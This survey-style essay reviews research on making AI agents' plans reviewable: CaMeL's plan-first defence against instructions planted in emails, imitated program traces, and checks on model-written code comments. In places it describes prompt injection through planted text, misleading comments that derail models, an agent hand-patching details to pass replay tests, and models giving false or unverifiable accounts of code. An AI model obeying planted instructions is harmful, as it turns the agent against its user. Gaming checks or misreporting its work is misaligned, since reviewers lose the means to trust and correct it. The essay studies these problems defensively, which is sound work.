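Agents read emails, web pages and documents that other people wrote, and a model may mistake text in them for instructions. CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by having the model write the whole plan before the agent reads any of them. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner model that sees the user's request and writes a complete program. A separate reader model handles the untrusted material, but only when the program calls it, and it can't change the program.

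Suppose a manager asks an agent to refund the shipping on whichever order the latest complaint is about. The planner could write this:

```python
email = latest_complaint()
order_id = ask_reader("Which order is this about?", email)
order = find_order(order_id)
refund(order.id, order.shipping)
```

An agent can write these four lines without seeing the email. The email will affect which order gets the refund, and therefore how much the shop pays, but it can't add a fifth line or replace `refund` with another action. Security researchers call the sequence of actions and conditions the control flow, and the movement of values through it the data flow. CaMeL fixes the control flow in advance, so a reviewer can read all of it before the code runs.

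The interpreter tracks data flow by labeling each value with its origin and who may access it, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025). Here `order_id` came from an email, and `order` depends on `order_id`, so both are labeled untrusted. Before every tool call, the interpreter applies that tool's policy, a short Python function that defines which data the tool may accept.

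Tallam and Miller say the default policy refuses any call whose inputs derive from untrusted data, even indirectly. Under that policy, the interpreter would stop the program at `find_order`, although the program does what the manager wanted. The shop could instead let `find_order` accept any order number, since looking up an order changes nothing, and allow `refund` only if the email's sender is the customer on that order. A reviewer could check these rules once, and the interpreter would then apply them to every plan.

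An interpreter can't label a plan written in prose this way, because prose has no values to label. But the labels only record where a value came from, so they don't show whether the planner chose the right one. If the planner had written `order.total` on the last line, the labels would have been the same and the shop would have overpaid again.

CaMeL's guarantees make the agent less useful. Tallam and Miller put its completion rate at 67% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks, such as sending email and booking travel, in which some of the data contains planted instructions. They attribute many of the failures to the default policy, which treats all untrusted data as equally risky. They also estimate that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls. At GPT-4's speeds, an agent that had to read ten emails could take more than 10 seconds. A company with hundreds of tools would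 have to maintain hundreds of policies, which could easily become inconsistent.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with and without its policies. CaMeL blocked every attack with the policies on, but it completed far fewer tasks. Without them, planted instructions affected the data in many runs, even though the plan was fixed. Writing the plan early therefore protects the agent only partly, and the policies that provide the rest of the protection also block much of its legitimate work.

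More precise tracking of data lets an agent complete some of the tasks that broader security rules prevent. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared two rules on AgentDojo with an agent based on GPT-4o. The agent completed 33.2% of its tasks under a rule that blocked every consequential action once its context contained untrusted content. It completed 62.5% under a rule based on where the inputs to each action had come from. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, which uses types for its checks, reports completion rates comparable to CaMeL's without separating the planner from the reader.

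These checks can also reduce how much people have to review. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), agents that tracked their data needed human approval 1.5 to 2.6 times less often than a basic agent, while completing as many tasks. Tallam and Miller warn that people who get too many approval requests start to accept them without reading them. With fewer requests, people may pay more attention to each one.

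### What the reviewer still can't see

In most products, the agent doesn't write the whole plan first. In *Code Mode*, a later Cloudflare post with the same main title, Carey says that the code "acts as a compact plan". But in the post's example, where a user asks an agent to protect a website from denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a site with traffic, no single program contains the whole plan. The agent writes four programs, choosing each after seeing the result of the one before.

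The post says the agent in that example can now update the site's security settings, but the printed programs only search the documentation and fetch existing settings. A reader can tell because every request uses GET, the web's method for retrieving data. The example may be abridged, but this kind of mismatch is easier to find in code than in a summary.

A function call can also look like ordinary code but depend on a model. *Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes REPL-Plan, in which the model writes code line by line and sees the output as it goes. If the model calls a function that doesn't exist, REPL-Plan starts another session with the model to carry it out. One program in the paper searches a simulated house by looping over locations and calling `location_closed()`, which returns true or false. A model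 session produces that answer by interpreting text such as "The cabinet 2 is closed."

Liu and colleagues did this deliberately, because strict code is bad at judgments like whether a product matches a shopper's description. The design worked well for its time, completing 97.0% of household tasks with a version of GPT-3.5. But a reviewer can't tell from the main program alone which functions are fixed rules and which are judgments that might differ on the next run, so they also need the record of each child session. The same applies to `ask_reader` in the complaint example, although its name at least shows that it is a judgment.

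Even in a complete plan, the most important choices may not be made until the plan runs. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes a task in which the agent had to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's planner wrote a loop with a branch for each available tool, so the contents of the file determined which tools would run. A reviewer could have read the entire program in advance without being able to predict what the agent would do.

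Plans also get much longer when the agent can't be sure what it will find. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner couldn't see the screen, so it had to prepare for cookie banners, failed clicks and other possibilities. The average plan had about 52 lines and 4 branches on AgentDojo, but 213 lines and 40 branches for computer use. Roughly half of the steps were fallbacks that didn't execute on any given run, but a reviewer would have to read them all to approve the plan in advance.

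The agents with these plans kept at most 57% of the performance that frontier models achieve when they can look at the screen before each action. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) points out that designs like CaMeL have mostly worked in simple settings with a few well-defined tools. It is harder to write a policy for a click than for a refund, because the same click command can log someone in or delete their files depending on what is on the screen.

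### Does a program that can be checked help the agent?

An agent can also write its beliefs about its surroundings as code, which software can then test against what happened. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?*, studied whether this improves agents' performance. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple video games with no instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error.

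Rodionov compared four versions of an agent on the 25 public games. The first only had to keep a written description of how the game worked. The second also had to maintain a program that simulated the game. The third received regular prompts to simplify its program, and the fourth also had to test the program by replay. In this test, software fed the recorded actions into the agent's program and compared each predicted screen with the real one, cell by cell, which can't be done with a written description.

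The scores combine the number of levels completed with how few actions the agent needed compared with people playing for the first time.

| OpenAI model and reasoning effort | Description only | With program | With program and simplification | With program, simplification and replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
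| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Requiring the agent to maintain a program helped in only one of the four settings. The version with replay tests did best in all four, but it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens as the version with only a description, by Rodionov's weighted count. The replay-test version also came with ready-made templates and testing software, so the tests may not account for all of the improvement. Using a better model or more reasoning often made a bigger difference than any of these requirements.

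In July 2026, Rodionov ran two updated versions with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. At the highest reasoning effort, the agent with only a description completed every level and scored 96.0, while the one with replay tests scored 98.8 and used about 3.4 times as many tokens. The games were public before OpenAI released this model, so they may have been in its training data.

The study measured scores, actions and tokens. It did not test whether people understood an agent's beliefs better from the program than from the description. It also did not compare agents that use code with agents that don't, because all four versions could write and run Python at any time. A program that passes the replay test is consistent with everything the agent has seen so far, but it may still be wrong about situations the agent hasn't met.

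The replay software would help a human reader in one way, by reporting a warning for every screen detail that the agent patches by hand. The agent can make such a patch to pass the test when it can't explain the detail.

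## What if the model only imitates running the program?

Python can divide eight by two, but it can't work out which sport an athlete plays. An agent's program can still call `sport_for("Serena Williams")` without defining the function, as long as a language model supplies the result. Some systems have the model write the entire trace of a program that doesn't exist. Such a trace can look just like the record of a real run, but no interpreter guarantees that its steps were executed correctly.

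### Python for some lines, the model for the rest

Li, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Chain of Code*, combined real and imitated execution. The model first writes a program, which may call undefined functions. The harness tries to run each line in Python. If Python raises an error, the model predicts how the line would have changed the program's variables, and the program continues in Python from the predicted values.

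In one example, the question lists an orange, a violin, two peaches, an apple, a pepper and three plums, and asks how many are fruits. The program loops over the objects, calls `is_fruit` on each and adds up the quantities. Python runs the loop and does the addition, while the model decides what counts as a fruit. The answer is 7, although botanists class the pepper as a fruit, which would make it 8. The trace records a true or false value for each object, so a reader can see how the model classified the pepper.

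Li and colleagues tested this on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks that were difficult for language models at the time. They mainly used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model now long out of date.

| Method | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Python where possible, model for the rest | 84 |
| Prose chain of thought | 72 |
| Model imitates the whole program, listing variables as it goes | 63 |
| Model imitates the whole program, giving only the answer | 57 |
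| Answer with no written reasoning | 55 |
| Python only | 48 |

Python alone did worst because a program that calls an undefined function crashes, and each crash counted as a failure. The combination did best on tasks that suited an algorithm. On tasks mostly about language, it did about as well as prose.

Combining Python with the model also removes a safeguard, because any line that fails goes to the model, even if the cause is an ordinary bug. If the refund program contained a misspelled variable name, Python would normally stop, but Chain of Code would have the model fill in a value and continue. So a reviewer needs a record of which lines Python ran.

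When the model predicts the result of a line, it also sees the original question, the earlier lines and the history of the variables. Its answer to `is_fruit('pepper')` can therefore depend on more than the call's one stated input.

### How well models imitate an interpreter

Much of the benefit of writing code disappears if nothing runs it. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, gave six models problems from 40 algorithmic tasks, including sorting, arithmetic and graph problems. The models got 17.2% right by reasoning in prose and 17.4% by writing a program and then simulating it in text. When Python ran the same programs, 48.8% of the answers were right. Python was right and the simulation wrong in 33.1% of cases, and the reverse was true in 1.6%.

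None of those six was a leading model in 2026, but stronger models make mistakes too. *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning* (2026) tested how well ten models could predict which functions real programs call. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 72.9% on a score that penalizes both missing and invented calls. Some of the invented calls were in branches that the program never took. This is a serious weakness for oversight, because a reviewer of the refund agent would first want to know whether it had called `refund`.

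A model that imitates an interpreter may also follow the comments, which a real interpreter ignores. Running the code in Python would refund order B, which was exactly 10 days late, but a model could follow the comment instead and write a trace without that refund.

*CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of conflict by having 17 models predict the output of programs. Inserting comments that contradicted the code lowered accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average when models answered without intermediate reasoning. Telling the models to ignore comments hardly helped. On one set of problems, DeepSeek-V3 scored 67.8% without comments and 39.7% with misleading ones, and the instruction raised the latter score to only 41.8%. The instruction helped more when the model reasoned step by step, raising its score with misleading comments from 70.2% to 82.1%, still below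 the 92.1% it reached without comments.

Plausible but false hints about the result affected some reasoning models much more than others. On the same problems, the hints lowered the score of OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high reasoning setting, from 100% to about 72%. DeepSeek-R1 lost less than one point.

Researchers can also train models to imitate execution better. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) recorded real programs running line by line, used a model to turn the records into prose, and trained models on about 80 million of these descriptions. Such training could make imitated traces more accurate, but running ordinary code is simpler. Imitation is only really necessary for steps like `sport_for`.

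### A trace with no program behind it

Cohen and Cohen (2024), in *Watch Your Steps*, dispensed with the program altogether. They wanted to make a chain of thought easier to analyze without limiting it to steps that Python can perform. In their method, Program Trace Prompting, the model sees an outline of a program with the code removed. For each function, the outline gives a name, a type signature (the types of its inputs and output) and a short description in English, much like this:

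```python
def sport_for(x: str) -> str:
    """Name the sport that goes with a player or an action."""
    ...
```

The outline also contains a few sample traces. Given a new question, such as whether "Serena Williams hit a home run" is plausible, the model writes a new trace in the same format:

```
Calling sport_for('Serena Williams')...
...sport_for returned 'tennis'
Calling sport_for('hit a home run')...
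...sport_for returned 'baseball'
Calling consistent_sports('tennis', 'baseball')...
...consistent_sports returned False
Final answer: no
```

The model here generated the calls, the results and the final answer as one piece of text, without running any function. Only the English description and the samples define each step.

For each task, Cohen and Cohen made the samples by writing a small Python program that worked only on the few example questions. For example, `sport_for` looked up its answers in a short list. They based the steps on existing prose examples for the same tasks so that they could compare the two formats fairly.

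The new format barely changed average accuracy for a June 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Across all 23 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, the model averaged 86.4% with traces and 85.5% with an ordinary chain of thought. It did significantly better with traces on three tasks and significantly worse on two. For example, accuracy rose from 73.7% to 87.9% on multistep arithmetic but fell from 53.3% to 40.0% on naming geometric shapes. Many smaller models did worse with traces than with prose.

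The model also kept to the format. It never invented a function name, and 99.3% of its calls were well formed, so ordinary software can split the traces into steps and list the inputs and output of each. That makes thousands of traces easier to review than they would be in prose. Correct formatting doesn't show that the steps are correct, or that the model reached each output the way it appears to in the trace.

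### Wrong answers without a wrong step

Cohen and Cohen sampled 30 questions per task, read every trace that led to a wrong answer, and marked the first step with a clearly incorrect output. They found such a step, which they call a local error, in 78% of the wrong traces. For example, `sport_for` might return "rugby" for a soccer player.

In the other 22%, which they call non-local errors, they couldn't mark any step as faulty. In their example, `sport_for` correctly returns "soccer" for the player Santi Cazorla and "NFL football and rugby" for scoring a touchdown. The next line then compares "rugby" with "NFL football and rugby" and returns true. The comparison is correct for the inputs it lists, but the first input should have been "soccer".

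This mistake can't happen in a real program that stores the first result in a variable and passes it on, because the interpreter copies the value exactly. In an imitated trace, the model has to write the value again. Cohen and Cohen say that copying from the wrong place was the most common non-local error and that even careful annotators found such errors hard to detect. A person who checks each line separately would miss the mistake.

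The 22% comes to only 18 traces, and 15 of them were in three tasks: closing brackets, naming shapes and judging formal arguments. Errors were more common in tasks where the order of steps varied more from question to question (a correlation of 0.51), but were almost unrelated to the number of steps (0.04). Cohen and Cohen suggest that the model sometimes learns the wrong procedure from the examples when the right one is complicated.

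*Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) reports a similar division in models that simulate real code. Its annotators marked the statement where the reasoning first went wrong, but they also needed categories for errors in the trace as a whole, such as contradictions between steps and steps that did not exist in the program.

### Steps that use more than their inputs

A reader who sees `sport_for('hit a home run')` will naturally assume that the result depends on those four words. Cohen and Cohen call a step modular if this is true. They write a trace as a series of steps in which step i has a function name Fᵢ, inputs Xᵢ and an output Yᵢ. The step is modular if

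P(Yᵢ | Fᵢ, Xᵢ) = P(Yᵢ | F₁…Fᵢ, X₁…Xᵢ, Y₁…Yᵢ₋₁)

The left side is the probability of each possible output when the model has only the step's name and inputs. The right side is the probability when it also has the rest of the trace so far. If they are equal, the rest of the trace makes no difference to the step's output.

Researchers can test this by running a step again in isolation. They choose a step from a finished trace and give the model the same outline, but ask only for that call with its stated inputs. They replace the old output in the trace with the new one, delete everything after it, and have the model write the rest again. If the step is modular, doing this for many questions should not change the overall pattern of traces. Cohen and Cohen compared the original and new traces by how many final answers were right, how many steps the traces had, and which functions they called in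 what order.

They also broke a step on purpose. The function `consistent_sports` needs two sports to compare, and they removed the first input from its definition and samples. In the Serena Williams trace, the call would become `consistent_sports('baseball')`, with no second sport to compare with baseball.

Accuracy did not fall. The model scored 97.4% on the sports questions with the proper version and 98.4% with the broken one, a difference of two questions out of 190. The missing sport still appeared a few lines earlier in the trace, where the model could use it.

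When the researchers ran the broken step in isolation, its output matched the original only 56.8% of the time, which is poor for a step that returns true or false. When they put these outputs into the traces, 97.4% of the final answers were still correct. The model often added another call to `consistent_sports` as it finished the trace, and this time it could read both sports and got the comparison right. The average trace grew from 4.30 steps to 4.65.

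When a model imitates a function call, it generates the output from all the text before it, not just the inputs in the parentheses. A real Python function can use only its inputs and whatever else its code refers to, and a reviewer can read that code. If a shop's agent imitated a step called `is_reasonable(complaint)`, the result might depend on the customer's name or the size of the order, even though the call mentions neither. CaMeL's labels would not reveal this, because they track values through a program that an interpreter actually runs.

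This sort of dependence was uncommon in the unmodified language tasks. Cohen and Cohen tested about 25 steps from 12 of these tasks and found a significant change for three. One of the three may have changed only because the model had to restart partway through the trace. The other two came from one task about errors in translations. Seven more steps showed changes that were significant before the standard correction for running many tests, but not after it.

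The results for the algorithmic tasks were less clear. Of seven steps tested, one was non-modular and another probably was. For three more, the researchers could draw no conclusion, because cutting a trace and restarting it seemed to change the outcome even when they left the step's output unchanged.

The test can detect a dependence, but it can't prove that a step is modular, because a larger sample might reveal a dependence that a smaller one didn't. The researchers had only 30 development questions per task. They also found that accuracy, the usual measure in experiments of this type, was the least sensitive of their three measures and would not have revealed the problem with the broken comparison at all.

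These models date from 2024, and nobody seems to have published the same test on current ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) contains related evidence from a somewhat newer model, Google's Gemma 3 12B. The model had to carry out a long series of steps without needing to refer back to much older turns. It did better when the researchers removed those turns, because it saw fewer of its own mistakes. This means that text irrelevant to the current step had been affecting the result.

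### Auditing the trace or restricting what the model sees

The regular format still allows some useful automatic checks. In *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write traces like these without examples in the prompt. They wrote short programs to audit its traces on medical calculations. For some calculations, the model had to extract facts from a patient's notes, apply a list of rules and add up the points.

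In 14.0% of the traces for these rule-based problems, the number of rule evaluations did not match the number of rules. Only 21% of those traces reached the right answer, compared with 47% of the others. In 20.3% of the traces for these problems, the model added up the points incorrectly, and accuracy was again more than 20 percentage points lower. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers prompted to write in the same format, showed a similar pattern. A reviewer could reasonably use such audits to decide which traces to read first.

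A trace can fail an audit and still reach the right answer. On problems that used a formula instead of rules, the written arithmetic failed an exact check in 49.0% of traces, yet those traces were as accurate as the rest. Rounding probably explains much of this, since the benchmark accepts answers within a tolerance.

These audits check only what is in the trace, so they can't detect what else the model used. The broken sports comparison would pass a check that every sentence has one comparison step, and nearly all of its answers were correct.

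A more direct solution is to stop the model from seeing anything except the inputs. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) does this with "pseudo-tools". Each looks like a function, but calling it starts a separate model call that receives only the function's description and inputs. An ordinary Python program can connect the steps, so the interpreter copies the values between them. Earlier text can't influence a step's result unless the program passes it in. CaMeL's `ask_reader` works in a similar way.

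In Cohen and Cohen's experiments, 16 steps with checkable answers were right 91.0% of the time in isolation and 97.5% within a trace, so isolation may reduce accuracy. But with DeepSeek-V3.1, a 2025 model, Kumar and colleagues' fixed programs averaged 64% on 19 tasks, compared with 56% for an agent that chose its own sequence of the same tools. The fixed programs also cost less than half as much to run. On the sports questions, the fixed programs scored 87% and the agent 88%, while a single prompt with no tools scored 65%.

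How much a reviewer learns from a pseudo-tool depends on its inputs. If the designer passes in a customer's entire email history, the step is modular by definition, but the reviewer can't tell which part of the history affected the result. Narrower inputs are more informative, though they may leave out something the model needs.

Kumar and colleagues also had models write the connecting programs. For three tasks, the models wrote pure Python that found the answers with text patterns and search and never called the pseudo-tools. Some of these programs were hundreds of steps long. Most worked well on new problems, and an interpreter ran every line, but they lacked the named steps that the designers had intended people to follow.

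## Do the comments describe the code correctly?

The interpreter ignores comments, so they can be false even when the program runs. Software engineers have studied mismatches between comments and code for years, mostly in documentation comments, which describe a whole function. The inline comments in a code plan are shorter, but they can be inaccurate in the same ways.

### How a comment can be wrong

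The refund program's comment gives the wrong condition, because it says "more than 10 days" where the code uses `>=`. *DocPrism* (Xu, Wahab and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar mismatch in a popular open-source project. According to the documentation, a function returned the highest index plus 1, but the code never added the 1.

A comment can also describe behavior that the code lacks. Xu and colleagues found a case in pandas, a widely used Python library, where a function, according to its comment, recorded each successful use of a calculation engine, but the code only set a test mode and cleared the old results. Or a comment may refer to something that doesn't exist, such as a `check_policy()` function that nobody wrote.

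Omissions are harder to judge. If the refund loop also closed each customer's account, the comment "Refund shipping on late orders" would still be true, but it would leave out what a manager most needs to know. Xu and colleagues don't treat omissions as errors, because documentation is meant to be shorter than code. That is reasonable for programmers who only want to use a function, but less so for someone deciding whether to let an agent act.

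*Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* (Eghbali, Liu and Pradel, 2026) proposes a strict test for omissions, in which a description is complete if a language model can rebuild the function from it, given the rest of the file. The paper's system rewrote each description up to five times, adding whatever the rebuilt code had lacked, and then made one last attempt to rebuild the function. It succeeded for only 53.4% of functions. Most comments in a code plan would surely fail this test, and a comment detailed enough to pass might take as long to read as the code.

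Finally, a comment can become false when someone edits the code. If the shop changed its limit to 14 days and the agent updated only the condition, the comment would still give the limit as 10 days. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) examined 475 accepted sets of code changes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had helped to write. People or agents revised 214 of them before projects accepted them. The agents often failed to keep comments and documentation consistent with the code, and people had to correct the mismatches.

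### How often models write false comments

Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024) counted such errors by hand in *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*. They had three models each describe 180 functions from Java projects without seeing the original comments. One researcher compared all 540 new comments with the original comments, the code and any functions it called, and labeled a comment inaccurate if it contained even one false statement. A second researcher independently labeled a subset, and the two then agreed on final labels for it. The first researcher's initial labels matched the final ones in 87% of those cases.

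At least half of the comments from StarCoder, an open model, were inaccurate, compared with a third of GPT-3.5's and a fifth of GPT-4's. The researchers picked functions with long original comments, so the models had a lot to describe and many chances to make a mistake.

Kang and colleagues sorted GPT-3.5's errors into four types:

- **Intended use.** One comment allowed every compression method on a list, although the developers supported only four. Nothing in the code showed this limit.
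- **Missing references.** Another comment mentioned a function called `addOption`, which wasn't in the relevant code.
- **Code the model couldn't see.** GPT-3.5 described an object as containing start and end positions, but the object's definition, which was not in the prompt, had no such fields.
- **Code the model could see.** A function returned "not a number" when one of its inputs wasn't positive, but the comment claimed that it raised an error.

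The last two types were more common. Agents often call tools whose code they can't read, so a comment about what the shop's `refund` function does might be partly a guess.

All three models are long out of date, and nobody seems to have published a similar count for comments written by current models. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) has the nearest figures, from a study of a 21,000-line Python tool written entirely by Claude models. Leith checked what Claude told the user about the code in chat, not the comments in the code. Claude was right in 94.3% of simple factual claims and 91.1% of explanations of how existing code worked. Between a fifth and a quarter of its responses contained at least one error.

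Two language models did the scoring, and a person who checked 400 of their verdicts agreed with nearly all of them. In one error, Claude told the user that certain functions were "called millions of times", although it had counted the calls 33 seconds earlier and found that no function had been called more than 296,681 times.

These rates probably give a rough idea of how well a recent model describes code, though they come from a single project. They may not apply to code plans, where the model usually writes the comment before the code. Claude and the models in Kang and colleagues' study were mostly describing code that already existed.

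*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) reports a much lower figure. It compared 23,247 sets of changes by coding agents with the agents' own summaries, and 1.7% of the summaries matched the code badly (8.7% for GitHub Copilot). But the study used a similarity score, which would probably still be very high if a summary had "more than" in place of "at least". Kang and colleagues tested four similarity measures on GPT-3.5's comments and found that none had a significant relationship with accuracy. So the 1.7% is better read as a rate of gross mismatch than as an error rate.

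Comments can also contradict each other. *Remember Your Trace* (Bae, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined AI systems that document whole codebases one piece at a time. A language model compared the descriptions of pairs of pieces where one depended on the other, and flagged conflicts in an average of 13% of the pairs.

People make these mistakes too. Among 1,991 functions from 20 popular projects, Xu and colleagues confirmed errors in the documentation or code of 11%. The true rate is probably higher, because they checked by hand only the functions their tool flagged.

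### Turning a comment into a test

Kang and colleagues also tried to detect false comments by running the code. They had GPT-3.5 turn each comment into statements of the form "WHEN this condition holds, THEN the function does this", and write three tests for each statement. Here are three such tests for the refund comment, "Refund shipping on orders more than 10 days late". The function `payments` runs the refund loop with a stand-in for the payment system and returns the amounts the loop would have paid.

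```python
# WHEN an order is 9 days late, THEN pay nothing
assert payments([order_a]) == {}

# WHEN an order is exactly 10 days late, THEN pay nothing
assert payments([order_b]) == {}

# WHEN an order is 14 days late, THEN refund the $5 shipping
assert payments([order_c]) == {"C": 5}
```

The code passes the first test. It fails the second because it pays $60 on order B, and the third because it pays $80 on order C instead of $5.

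The model that writes the tests should not be given the code. If its input included `>=`, it might write a test that requires a refund on order B, and the faulty program would pass. Kang and colleagues therefore gave GPT-3.5 the comment and the function's name and inputs, but not the body. They also supplied some background on the surrounding class and a few example tests.

One failed test doesn't prove that a comment is false, because the test itself may be wrong. Kang and colleagues assume only that code is more likely to pass a test if the comment behind it is accurate. Let p₁ be the chance of passing with an accurate comment and p₂ the chance with an inaccurate one. By Bayes' rule, each pass multiplies the odds that the comment is accurate by p₁/p₂, which is more than 1, and each failure multiplies them by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂), which is less than 1. Taking logarithms turns this into a simple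 score:

score = passes − w × failures

The weight w is the number of passes needed to offset one failure. The method worked best when w was above 10, probably because a mostly correct comment can pass many tests and still contain one false statement. In the main experiments w was 100, which gives the refund comment a score of 1 − 200 = −199.

The score was helpful but far from reliable. One cutoff would have removed 46% of GPT-3.5's inaccurate comments and kept 72% of its accurate ones. These figures exclude comments with errors about intended use or missing references, which the tests are not designed to catch. Some accurate comments failed because the tests were faulty. One comment noted that a function was deprecated, meaning that developers should stop using it. GPT-3.5 wrongly inferred that the function would do nothing, and the test failed because the function still worked.

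*CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) reduces such false alarms by having a model write a second program from the documentation alone. It reports a mismatch only if the new program passes every test that the original code passes and at least one that the original fails. A test based on an invented claim, like the one about the deprecated function, would usually fail on both programs, so CASCADE would ignore it.

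A confirmed mismatch still doesn't show whether the comment or the code is at fault. Kiecker and colleagues ran CASCADE on real projects and reported 13 mismatches, 10 of which developers have since fixed. One was in a random number generator whose documentation was correct but whose code crashed near the top of the documented range.

### What each kind of detector misses

Another approach is to ask a language model whether the comment matches the code. Kiecker and colleagues compared this approach with testing. Their dataset contained 71 documented functions from Java projects whose developers had later corrected the documentation, and the 71 corrected versions. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, for both approaches. Since half of the descriptions were wrong, random flagging would be right about 50% of the time.

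| Method | Share of flags that were right (%) | Share of mismatches found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model whether the two are consistent | 53 | 67 |
| Ask the model whether there is an inconsistency | 56 | 54 |
| Flag any failed test | 60 | 59 |
| CASCADE | 88 | 21 |

CASCADE's flags are worth reading, but it missed nearly four-fifths of the mismatches. Often the tests did not compile, or none of them used an input that would have revealed the difference. For the refund program, an order exactly 10 days late is such an input. When Kiecker and colleagues reduced the share of mismatches to one in ten, only 39% of CASCADE's flags were correct, compared with 10–20% for the model's direct answers.

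Tests based on a comment also tend to miss behavior the comment leaves out, because they check only what it claims. If the refund loop also closed accounts, all three tests above would give the same results. CASCADE did find one omission, in the documentation of a function that set a new value but returned the difference from the old one. The generated tests exposed it because they happened to check that the function returned the new value.

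A model acting as judge, by contrast, flags too many omissions. When Xu and colleagues simply asked GPT-4.1 to find inconsistencies, it flagged 82–91% of functions, and many of the problems it reported were details that the documentation had left out. Their own tool uses a model to sort the reported problems by type, then discards the omissions. With an open model from 2024, the tool flagged 17% of functions, and 63% of its flags were correct.

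The wording of the question also affects a judge's answer. One Java function was case-sensitive, although its documentation described it as case-insensitive. GPT-4.1 mini usually answered no when the researchers asked whether the code and documentation were inconsistent, but it sometimes also answered no when they asked whether the two were consistent. A current model would probably be a better judge, but these studies don't show how much better.

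Static analysis, in which software examines the code without running it, gives the same result every time and is very good at finding references to things that don't exist. *Citation Discipline in Spec-Driven Development* (2026) had models cite a numbered requirement for the code they wrote, then used a simple search to flag any number that wasn't in the specification. This caught 86.4% of the hallucinations from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with no false alarms, but it caught none when the code had no citations. The search also doesn't check whether the code meets the requirement it cites, so the refund program could cite the shop's real shipping policy and still pay too much.

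Static checkers that compare the meaning of comments and code work well only on narrow kinds of claim. Xu and colleagues describe one for the language Rust that is right more than 95% of the time, but it covers only number ranges, positions in lists and whether a collection is empty. A similar checker could match "more than 10" with `> 10` and catch the refund program's wrong symbol. The case-sensitive function would be harder to check because the comparison happens several calls deeper in the code.

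### Comments about motive

Suppose the model fixes the refund condition and adds the comment "`>` chosen because it is safer". A test can confirm that the code now skips an order exactly 10 days late. But a test can't check the stated reason, "because it is safer", since it doesn't imply any particular output.

A reviewer could test part of the claim by defining "safer" to mean that the program never pays more than the shipping charge. Even if the program passed that test, the model might have chosen `>` for another reason, such as the wording of the manager's request. Testing the code can't show which reason is the real one, because the code would be the same either way.

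Language models often seem to make claims that go beyond the code they describe. For *ReFEree* (2026), Bae, Na and colleagues had three people look for errors in 300 descriptions of code written by language models. In 33% of the errors, the model had added irrelevant material or a purpose or use that nobody could verify from the code. Another 35% were wrong accounts of what the code did, and the rest were mostly wrong names and types. The researchers consider the unverifiable claims more deceptive than a misreading of the code, because they present something ungrounded as fact.

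A reviewer can ask a human programmer what they intended, but asking a model only produces another explanation, which may be as wrong as Claude's claim that it added numbers by carrying the 1.

Many comments combine a motive with claims that a reviewer can check. One example is "Skip orders shipped by Acme because Acme already compensates for delays". A reviewer can test whether the loop skips those orders and read the shop's contract with Acme to see whether Acme pays compensation. Both claims could be true even if the model skipped the orders for some other reason.

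## Do the comments change the code that follows?

In the refund program, the model wrote `>=` directly below a comment that gave the limit as "more than 10 days". So a comment doesn't fully determine the code, though it could still influence it. Researchers measure this influence by removing or changing the comments and having the model write the code again.

If comments change the code that an agent writes after them, a false comment can cause a bug, and a reviewer might prevent one by correcting a comment early. Otherwise, comments would only describe the code for the reader.

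### What happens without comments

Some of the earliest evidence comes from plans for a robot in a simulated house. In *ProgPrompt*, Singh, Blukis and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, write Python programs for tasks such as microwaving salmon. Their prompt listed the available actions and objects, then showed three finished programs as examples. Comments like "# grab salmon" divided each example into stages. Assertions checked conditions, such as whether the robot was close to the salmon, and triggered a recovery step if a condition wasn't met.

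The researchers removed the comments, the assertions or both from the examples. When the examples had assertions, GPT-3's plans succeeded 34% of the time with comments and 30% without. When the examples had no assertions, the figures were 28% and 18%. The samples are small. Each percentage comes from 50 runs (10 tasks run 5 times each), so the difference is 17 successes against 15 with assertions, and 14 against 9 without them.

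Comments had a clearer effect on the share of planned actions the robot could carry out. Without comments, this share fell from 84% to 65% in plans with assertions and from 82% to 68% in plans without them. Singh and colleagues suggest that stating the immediate goal in a comment makes the plan less likely to stray from that goal or repeat steps. However, removing comments from the examples changes both the model's prompt and its output, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the comments the model writes.

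Lyu and colleagues ran a similar ablation on Faithful Chain-of-Thought, a method in which a solver runs the commented program. Removing every comment from the examples changed Codex's accuracy by less than 2 points on grade-school math, dates and robot errands.

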